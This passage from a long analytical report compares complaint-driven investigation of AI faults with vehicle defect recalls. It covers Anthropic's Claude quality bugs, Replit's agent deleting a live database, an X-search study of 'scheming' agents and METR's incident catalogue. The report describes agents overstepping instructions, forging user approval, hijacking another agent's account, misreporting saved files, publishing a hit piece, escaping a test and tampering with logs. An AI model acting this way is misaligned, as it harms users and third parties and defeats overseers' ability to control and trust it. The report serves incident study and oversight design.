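The reports also contradicted each other. After one message in a conversation went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing unusual. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and was below 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's. Each fault had its own symptoms and affected different models, so the complaints together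 looked random.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still finish a test task. Anthropic also admitted relying too much on tests with noisy results. It has since promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce. A user who presses the feedback button gives engineers a specific conversation to examine, much as a driver who includes a vehicle identification number in a complaint gives investigators a specific vehicle.

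Engineers could have learned a lot without reading anyone's conversation if the complaints had included a record of which server answered. In the invented example, the early fault raises complaints from 1,000 to 1,024, which is too small a change to notice. But 32 of the 1,024 come from the wrong servers, where about eight would be normal. The same comparison of shares exposes an unusual car model. Social media posts usually lack the detail this comparison needs.

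At the end of August Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. This helps explain why a company might wait before acting on such complaints. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), published on 9 September, was the company's first public account of the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 faults and credited detailed user reports with helping to find them.

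In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a customer complains that people paying $200 a month had put up with bad output for weeks before Anthropic explained anything. The customer also describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Anthropic has confirmed a fault in Opus 4.1 only for 25 to 28 August. The customer may have met that fault, another one that nobody found, or an ordinary limit of the model, but there is no way to tell which without a date and a log.

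After Anthropic rolled back the faulty code for Haiku 3.5, it noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fit the same bug, so it rolled back the code for that model too. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never managed to reproduce the bug there.

Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. His criticism was reasonable, since a model's overall score is an indirect check of whether one function works. But the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated things, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so a simple test could easily have missed it.

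### Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained again, this time that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March and, as before, found three causes with different dates. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long delays made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default, and on 7 April the company restored the old one.

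On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, to save money when the user returned. Instead it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, so it went on editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had started. Some users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because the missing reasoning prevented the software from reusing stored work.

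The bug produced two kinds of complaint, as GM's faulty ignition switch had with stalls and airbags. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days. Anthropic had trouble reproducing it at first because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions.

The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction to the agent's system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Scores later fell by 3 percent on one test in a wider set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) treats one user's successful workaround as confirmation that the word limits did damage, but Anthropic's comparison of results with and without the instruction is much better evidence.

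Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as its customers, and that it would test every system prompt change more widely and release risky changes gradually. The company had already promised more sensitive tests in September 2025, but in March its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described. The earlier faults were in the servers, however, and better server tests would not have caught the later ones, which were in the product built on top of the servers.

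### Replit: one complaint about a deleted database

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an application with it. He told the agent to stop making changes, warning it eleven times in capital letters by SaaStr's count. The agent still deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

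The agent also told Lemkin that nothing could be recovered. He found that this was false and wrote on X on 18 July that the rollback had worked (post reproduced by LatestLY). The machine-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still refers to permanent data loss, so anyone who graded severity from that entry would overrate the harm.

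Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable", and promised a refund and a post-mortem, according to NDTV. The product changes followed over seven weeks:

- On 21 July Replit announced separate databases for development and live data, at first as a trial for new applications, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs.
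- By 1 August the agent could consult Replit's own documentation, as Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) records. This addressed the false claim about recovery, since the agent had previously lacked access to the instructions for restoring a database.
- On 5 September, in Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025), the company introduced a mode for planning work with the agent before it builds anything.

Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions as connected to the development database, so that later changes there do not directly alter live data.

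One complaint was enough because the danger was obvious from the design. The agent had been working directly on the database that held live data, so Replit could tell without a complaint rate that the same thing could happen to other customers. Replit also did not need to know why the agent had ignored its instructions, because keeping it away from live data works whatever the reason. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reports the agent's own explanation, which was that it panicked when its queries came back empty. That explanation is poor evidence because the agent had just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

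Lemkin's complaint may have sped up the change more than caused it. Replit had probably begun the work earlier, because separating two databases for every new application is a lot to design in a weekend. Lemkin also had a large audience, and the chief executive might have taken longer to answer an unknown customer.

Lemkin wanted a freeze that the agent could not break, and SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would provide one. Separate databases protect the live data but don't stop an agent from changing code it was told to leave alone.

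### How long the companies took

In the table, "recognition" is the date the company accepted that something was wrong or, in Anthropic's two cases, began to investigate. "Repair" is the period in which the main fixes reached users.

| Case | First complaints | Recognition | Repair | Complaint to recognition | Recognition to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 to 27 April | 27 April | 29 April | 3 days at most | 2 days |
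| Claude, 2025 | Early August | Late August | 2 to 18 September | About 3 weeks | Days to about 3 weeks |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Early March | Early March | 7 to 20 April | Days | About 4 to 7 weeks |
| Replit, 2025 | 18 July | 20 July | 21 July to 5 September | 2 days | 1 to 47 days |

The Claude Code row makes Anthropic look slower than it was with two of the three faults, because those two did not yet exist in early March.

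Vehicle cases can take far longer. The audited preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019 averaged 617 days, the phantom braking case took more than four years, and GM's ignition switch recall came almost 11 years after an owner first complained of a stall.

These figures make the AI companies look better than they should. NHTSA's investigators have to get evidence from a manufacturer that may disagree with them, while OpenAI could act without anyone else's agreement. The table also includes only AI cases in which the company found a fault, fixed it and then wrote or spoke about it. Valid complaints that a company dismissed are missing because they have no post-mortem or repair date.

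Waymo is a fairer comparison, because it too could update its whole fleet remotely. Its school bus fix took eight weeks from the first incident, about as long as Anthropic took in 2025. Central control of the software probably explains more of the speed than anything specific to AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers they control or reach through partners, and they had kept earlier versions, so they could restore one without asking users to do anything. Changing a system prompt is even faster, and OpenAI did it in one night. Because a rollback takes so little effort, Anthropic could roll back Sonnet 4 on suspicion alone. Replit had to build a planning mode because no older version had one. A rollback also cannot undo changes an agent has already made to a user's files.

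### What was missing

Nearly everything known about the causes comes from the companies. In 2025 some customers suspected that Anthropic was making its models worse to cope with demand, and the customer who complained about the $200 subscription noted that new usage limits had arrived in the same weeks. Anthropic denied ever making its models worse for this reason. The denial is plausible, since the three faults explain the complaints well, but a defects office would have sent an information request for the record of every server change.

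An outside investigator might also have asked about Anthropic's wording. In a 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The same post described its deliberate choice of a setting that gave slightly worse results in exchange for speed. Calling this a trade-off is defensible because Anthropic had told users about the setting and let them change it, but the company itself decided whether to call it a trade-off or degradation.

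None of the companies published a threshold, such as a number of complaints per million tasks, that would oblige it to investigate. NHTSA has at least published a risk grid, though not its cut-offs. OpenAI's account records only that the problem was clear by Sunday. A user whose complaint leads to no action therefore cannot tell whether the company judged the problem too rare or too mild, or never read the complaint.

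Carmakers must notify owners of a recall, but that duty does not cover chatbots or coding agents. Neither OpenAI's fuller account nor Anthropic's post-mortems describe individual notices to the people affected. Anthropic had worked out what share of Claude Code users had been sent to a wrong server, so it could presumably have identified them. A programmer who accepted code from Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September 2025 had good reason to check it again. In April 2026 Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, which made up for some of the lost work, but users could not learn from the reset which of their sessions had continued without the agent's earlier reasoning.

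## Searching public posts for misbehaving AI agents

Jason Lemkin complained about Replit publicly on X, but the records that could confirm his posts stayed with the company. Many other people post screenshots when an AI agent does something they told it not to do. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for such posts about any company's agents. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy institute in London, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. Such a search does not need AI companies' cooperation and could pick up a case within minutes. But unlike NHTSA, which can demand a carmaker's records, the researchers cannot require AI companies to hand over theirs.

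### What counts as scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system's goals are misaligned if they differ from what its developer, deployer or user intends. It pursues them covertly if it hides its actions, aims or abilities from the people who oversee it. An agent that deletes a folder against instructions and then reports that the folder is safe may meet both conditions.

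"Scheming-related" is a much wider term. It includes behaviour that meets only one of the conditions, such as openly ignoring an order to stop, and anything that might be an early form of scheming or help researchers understand it. All the study's counts are of scheming-related incidents. The researchers think that some were scheming in the strict sense, but that it is hard to be sure in any single case.

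They also try to leave out ordinary errors. A defects office would want those included, because a user whose agent misread a folder name has still lost the folder. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted to find out whether behaviour seen in laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use. Those tests are often artificial, and a model may act differently when it recognises one.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

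The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it did three things:

- mentioned AI, either by a product name such as "Claude" or by a general word such as "chatbot"
- contained a word linked to scheming, such as "rogue", "delete" or "without permission", or a sign of shock, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji
- included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation

The researchers required an image or link because they wanted to see what the AI system had written or done, not just a user's description of it.

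A fast, cheap language model then graded each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high. It was instructed to grade generously, because a stronger model would read the posts that passed. Apparently only posts graded high passed. This step removed 94.6 percent of the posts.

The stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 3 meant that an ordinary error or a misunderstanding explained the behaviour at least as well as scheming did. A score of 5 meant that a transcript or screenshot made the ordinary explanations less plausible, although the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post was not fully credible. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 was for unmistakably strategic and covert behaviour. The model's instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt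 and to mark down jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias, and behaviour that users had provoked on purpose. Posts that scored at least 5 counted as credible, unless they described an experiment.

Finally, software merged posts about the same event. It grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. A review of the larger groups corrected some of the results.

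| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the query | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the cheap model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A cut-off of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. The score also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a trivial incident with strong evidence can get the same 5 as a disastrous one with weak evidence. The two would be far apart on NHTSA's risk grid, though the model did score harm separately.

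Merging posts about the same event prevented one large overcount, because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single incident. An agent running on OpenClaw, a free framework for building personal agents, had deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she was telling it to stop.

The review also introduced a few errors. It split five posts about Replit into five incidents, but the study describes two of them as concerning a deleted production database (evidently Lemkin's, from three months before the search period began), two as concerning a wiped codebase, and one as a round-up of mishaps with several agents. The split adds only about three incidents to the total. The study also calls this step a manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

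### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between two scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. The resulting measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

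Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. The researchers averaged the experts' scores into a consensus, after a discussion of any that were more than two points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to that consensus, at 0.77, and gave nearly the same scores when it scored the same post again. Four of the other eight models reached only moderate agreement, and one did worse.

The model did about as well as one expert, although its agreement with the experts' average score (0.77) was higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.70). An average of two scores contains less random error than a single score, so it is easier to agree with. If the model and both experts were equally accurate and made independent errors, an agreement of 0.70 between the experts would imply about 0.76 between the model and their average. The model did slightly worse than one expert if choosing the best of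 nine on the same 52 posts inflated its figure.

The incident count could also be wrong even if kappa is high. If one reader gives a post 4 and another gives it 5, kappa hardly falls, but that one point decides whether the incident is counted, and three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas in the real search fewer than one post in 200 reached the cut-off. If the model wrongly accepted just one in 500 unsuitable posts, about 370 of the 895 credible posts would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. Having experts score a random sample of 100 of the 895 posts would have been a more direct check.

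### What the agents did

In one case, Claude wrote a message approving a website deployment as if the user had sent it. It then deployed the site, deleting files in the process, and attributed the message to the user. In another, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over a second agent's account and kept posting. In a third, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed to a user that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data.

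Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, but some was not. Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of a service that held two and a half years of students' work. When a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstood instructions may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does.

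Several of the published examples also rely on what an AI system wrote after its user confronted it. One agent agreed that a "control bias" had led it to recommend a design that kept it at the centre. Models tend to agree with their users, so these statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted. Evidence of the action itself, such as a deleted drive, is much better.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

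The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code, and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". It later posted an apology.

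The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days. Shambaugh reproduces the statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had instructed it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running.

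The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the file as evidence that nobody had designed the agent to behave this way. That is fair for the attack itself, but an agent ordered not to back down is more likely to retaliate. The agent also published the attack under its own name, so it was hardly covert. The highest-scored incident in the study is therefore probably only scheming-related, rather than scheming, under the study's own definition.

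The facts remain uncertain even in this case, which people investigated far more closely than most. The Shamblog estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human posing as an AI wrote it. The agent worked continuously for 59 hours and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, which suggests that it acted alone. But the operator is anonymous and could have invented the file, and the only public record of the agent's activity is on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could have reconstructed what happened. A complete agent log would probably show whether the agent acted on its own.

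### Fabricated and exaggerated reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss the risk that a person might fake a screenshot, exaggerate what happened, mistake an ordinary error for deceit, or present an experiment as real use. They regard links to shared conversations as reliable because users cannot alter them. But agents often work outside chatbot conversations, so the evidence about them is more often a screenshot. A user can crop out the instruction that explains the behaviour.

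The main safeguard against fake screenshots is the scoring prompt, which told the model to reject likely jokes and scams and to judge whether the evidence was plausible. This should catch clumsy fakes, but a careful fake looks just like a real case. The prompt also told the model to give 0 to any post without a transcript, but at least one such post got through. It described an agent that published malicious software packages, and the researchers consider it authentic. They looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the original posters when more certainty matters.

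Some people have a reason to deceive, even if it is just to get attention. Within two hours of the matplotlib story going viral, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, though Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists rather than the operator. The Shamblog mentions an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

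The researchers compare their data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Any single report may be wrong, but together they are useful. The comparison is reasonable for finding new kinds of misbehaviour that someone can then test. It works for measuring a trend only if the share of false reports stays roughly constant, and publicity could easily change it.

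Accurate reports can also become exaggerated as they spread. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, which treats a monthly count from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as an incident itself. The entry lists injury to people among the harms, although the Centre had stressed that most of its cases did no significant harm.

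### Whether misbehaviour rose fivefold

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. In the same period, posts that passed the cheap model rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the two post counts as baselines, arguing that if people had only been talking more about deceptive AI, credible incidents should have risen no faster than the posts.

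Statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for the increase. The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts and found growth of about 47 percent a month. When they controlled for the volume of discussion, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008. Over the 120 days from the middle of the first month to the middle of the last, the first coefficient gives a 4.8-fold rise (e^1.56) and the second a 2.6-fold rise (e^0.96). Growth in discussion may therefore account for much of the increase, but not all of it.

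The remainder could still come from wider use. If agents carried out three times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, and users were 1.6 times as likely to post evidence of a failure, reported incidents would rise 4.8-fold without any agent behaving worse. Neither of the study's baselines measures the number of tasks. During the search period, OpenClaw appeared, in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable models for agents.

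People who switch from a chatbot to an agent can also post stronger evidence of misbehavior. A screenshot can show an agent emptying an inbox, whereas a chatbot's false statement is hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. A move towards agents could therefore explain why the share of screened-in posts that counted as credible incidents rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes of the increase. They also say they cannot measure that tendency with their method without knowing how many interactions there were. But they write that incidents "are increasing sharply", when their data can show only that credible reports increased.

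### The count in July 2026

The Centre has continued the search as the Loss of Control Observatory. It counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Several reports led with the increase, including The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 alone, but that figure may include the last months of 2025.

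The doubling was from a low base of 5.3 incidents a day in June. July's 306 incidents averaged 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. The 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, but that was only 8 percent above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the Observatory has kept the same method, its count roughly halved between March and June and then recovered. Use of agents was probably growing throughout, so reports per task may well have fallen since March. But users may have stopped reporting a familiar problem, as with phantom braking.

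News coverage probably caused at least some of the July increase. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* traces a run of alarming stories to that month, when an OpenAI system broke into another company's server to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own systems. By September, Techdirt was complaining in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) about months of talk of "rogue" agents.

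Publicity can affect what this search finds by changing the words people use, which can't happen with a complaint form. A programmer who would once have posted a screenshot with the comment "that was dumb" may now write that the agent went rogue, and the search will find the post because "rogue" is one of the study's search terms. People retelling the news should have less effect, because the search requires an image and merges posts about the same event.

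The Observatory could estimate the publicity effect by recording when each incident happened as well as when the user posted it, as NHTSA did with the Toyota complaints. Publishing the number of screened-in posts each month, as the original study did, would also help. If that number also doubled in July, the increase in incidents would be much less surprising.

Individual cases are informative whatever the trend. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that, without its user's knowledge, removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent apologised but could not restore the other person's position. The victim, who was not the agent's user, would have had no reason to suspect an AI agent. The Observatory also reports that a growing share of its incidents are in the more severe categories.

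### What the search misses

An incident enters the data only if a user notices it, recognises it as unusual and posts it on X with an image or link, in words that match the search terms. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. The published search terms are in English, and many companies forbid staff to share their work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but cannot tell by how much.

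Experts could measure part of the gap by reading a random sample of the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model discarded, but the sample would have to be large. Even if they read 10,000 posts and found nothing credible, the rest could still include about 960 credible posts, more than the 895 that the search found.

A second source would help account for incidents that never appear on X. Suppose a separate search of Reddit found 200 incidents, of which 20 were also among the 698 found on X. If the two searches were independent, the X search would have found about a tenth of all incidents, so the total would be about 7,000. But people tend to post the most striking cases on both sites, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

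Searching more platforms would not reveal incidents that nobody noticed. This limitation matters most for scheming in the strict sense, because users can report an agent's concealment only when it fails.

The search does find cases that other collections miss. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026. The Observatory counted more than twice as many in July alone. But companies hold far more cases. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry number at least in the tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused harm. That figure and the Observatory's may not cover the same kinds of events, so dividing the Observatory's count by the industry figure would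 not give a reporting rate.

### How the funnel differs from NHTSA's

In 2019 NHTSA found that 43 percent of its complaints needed further review, while the cheap model passed only 5.4 percent of posts. This difference is expected because people fill in a government form to report a fault, whereas a keyword search also collects jokes, advertisements and arguments about the news.

A more important difference is that NHTSA uses complaints to find a defect that many vehicles may share, while the X search produces a list of individual events. Six posts about Claude deleting data were counted as separate events because the users had lost different things, including a mobile app's directory, a database and a Downloads folder. That is the right way to count events, but a defects office would also ask whether any of the six shared a fault condition.

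The published cases contain at least one pattern that such an office might investigate. In the original study, Claude forged its user's approval for a deployment. IT之家 lists three similar cases from the Observatory's report. One agent inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, one imitated its user's writing style to fake an order to delete a source code folder, and one forged an authorisation that a human was supposed to give. In each case, a safeguard that depends on the user's consent stopped working. The cases may also share a cause, perhaps software that fails to separate text the model generates from text the user types.

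To find out, an investigator would need the product, the version and the agent log for each case. A screenshot on X may show the product but not the version, and the Observatory cannot make anyone hand over the log.

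## What agent records show that user reports do not

Like every other complaint system, the search of X could find only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed. Before users complain, they have to see that something happened, realise that the agent did it, and know that they hadn't asked for it.

An agent log can contain evidence of actions that nobody noticed. For five months, OpenAI used software to monitor tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the software flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others they had not reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the most serious alert.

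How much this proves depends on how many reports employees made. If they made 30 and the software flagged all 30, it could still be missing nearly 10 percent of similar cases, because software with a 9.5 percent miss rate would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging all 30 (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). The software could also be worse at finding misbehaviour that people overlook, since whatever hides an action from a user may hide it from the software too.

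### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them, from three sources:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of companies' models.
- 24 came from public documents. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use.
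- Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, so a complaint system would probably miss incidents like these.

In its risk grid, NHTSA considers only whether a typical driver would notice a fault. METR instead sorted incidents into four tiers by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, although seven of them came from its own system card.

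METR found that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if companies applied it. This is encouraging, but METR could list only incidents that somebody had already caught, so its catalogue would probably not include a case where an agent had successfully erased the evidence.

Companies also have to look at the logs in time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They carried out about 17,600 actions there over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Greenblatt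 (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. Investigators found out anyway, but companies can no longer assume that agents won't alter their records.

Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from the catalogue. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of the entries come from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. Public descriptions are often too short to grade with confidence. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

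The severity of the known cases is still a reason to look for others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone knowing. Some of the catalogued incidents came close to what starting one would require, though METR thinks the agents were far from able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

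Monitoring every log produces false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave in 100 of them. If the monitoring software flags 95 of those 100 and one in 1,000 of the harmless tasks, staff will have nearly 1,100 logs to read, and more than nine in ten will contain nothing wrong. Complaints are a useful supplement because they direct staff to particular logs.

### What investigators need to know

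Once someone has found an incident, an investigator needs enough information to work out its cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrowed from the way aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

- **System factors** are design choices that stay the same from one task to the next, such as the training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools).
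- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task. The instruction may be vague, a tool may fail, or a web page may contain text that redirects the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws in an agent's observable behaviour and do not assume that it thinks as a person does.

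An incident can have causes of all three kinds, and separating them helps because each kind needs a different repair. If a web page leads an agent to send out private data, the developer can filter what the agent reads (a system change) or block the page (a contextual one).

Ezell and colleagues want an incident report to include the exact versions of the model and the system around it, the tools and their versions, and the non-sensitive parts of the log. The developer should keep much more in case investigators ask for it: the full inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised user identifiers, a list of changes in each new version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. In a shopping task, for example, the tool's state would include the contents of the basket.

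They also want developers to keep the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The trace can reveal a false assumption, but they warn that it does not always match how the model reached its decision. An investigator should therefore treat it more like a driver's statement than like data from a crash recorder.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of 23 experts to work out what to record when someone attacks an agent. Their list adds every change to the agent's stored memory, every message between agents, and the chain of people and agents that passed a task along. It also separates what the agent was allowed to do from what it did. For example, an agent may have permission to publish code without asking, but a person may have approved it in the case under investigation. The researchers want this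 evidence stored so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it unnoticed.

Their list is for attacks, but much of it would also help with ordinary misbehaviour. For example, if an agent loses a user's prohibition when it condenses a long session, the full record of what it stored and discarded would show when the prohibition disappeared.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 prominent systems for reporting AI faults. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the user had reached it and where the user was, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Without the version, nobody can tell whether complaints began with a particular update.

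### "The agent emailed the wrong people"

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a draft budget to "the Harbour team". The draft goes to 19 people, 11 of whom work for the client and should not have seen it. The user complains that the agent emailed the wrong people.

The complaint and the sent email are enough to confirm what happened. An investigator with 20 similar complaints could group them by consequence and see that the problem is probably not a one-off. But the user's account fits at least five explanations:

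| Possible explanation | Kind of cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Contextual | The exact wording, and what the user meant by it |
| The address book was out of date | Contextual | The address book's reply to the agent |
| Something the agent had read told it to add recipients | Contextual | The text it read and where that text came from |
| The model had the right list and chose another | Cognitive | What went into the model and what came out |
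| The scaffolding altered the list | System | The address book's reply compared with what reached the model |

Now suppose the investigator has the agent log. The address book returned two lists, "Harbour staff" with eight names and "Harbour all" with 19. Only the second reached the model, because the scaffolding had cut off part of the reply. The developer's list of changes shows that an update introduced this fault two days earlier. From the complaint, the model seemed careless, but retraining it would not have fixed the problem.

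If the developer had logged only the model's inputs and outputs, the investigator would have seen one list arrive and the agent use it, and could have wrongly blamed the address book. This is a good reason to log each component separately, as Ezell and colleagues advise.

The developer can then search its other logs for the same fault. Suppose the address book has returned more than one list 240 times since the update, and in 60 of those cases the agent emailed the wrong one. If only three users complained, the developer has found 57 cases that no one reported, and can warn the affected users while they still have a chance to limit the damage.

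Even so, the investigator has to ask the user what "the Harbour team" meant, because the log does not show it. If the user's colleagues always use that name for all 19 people, the agent did what most of them would have expected.

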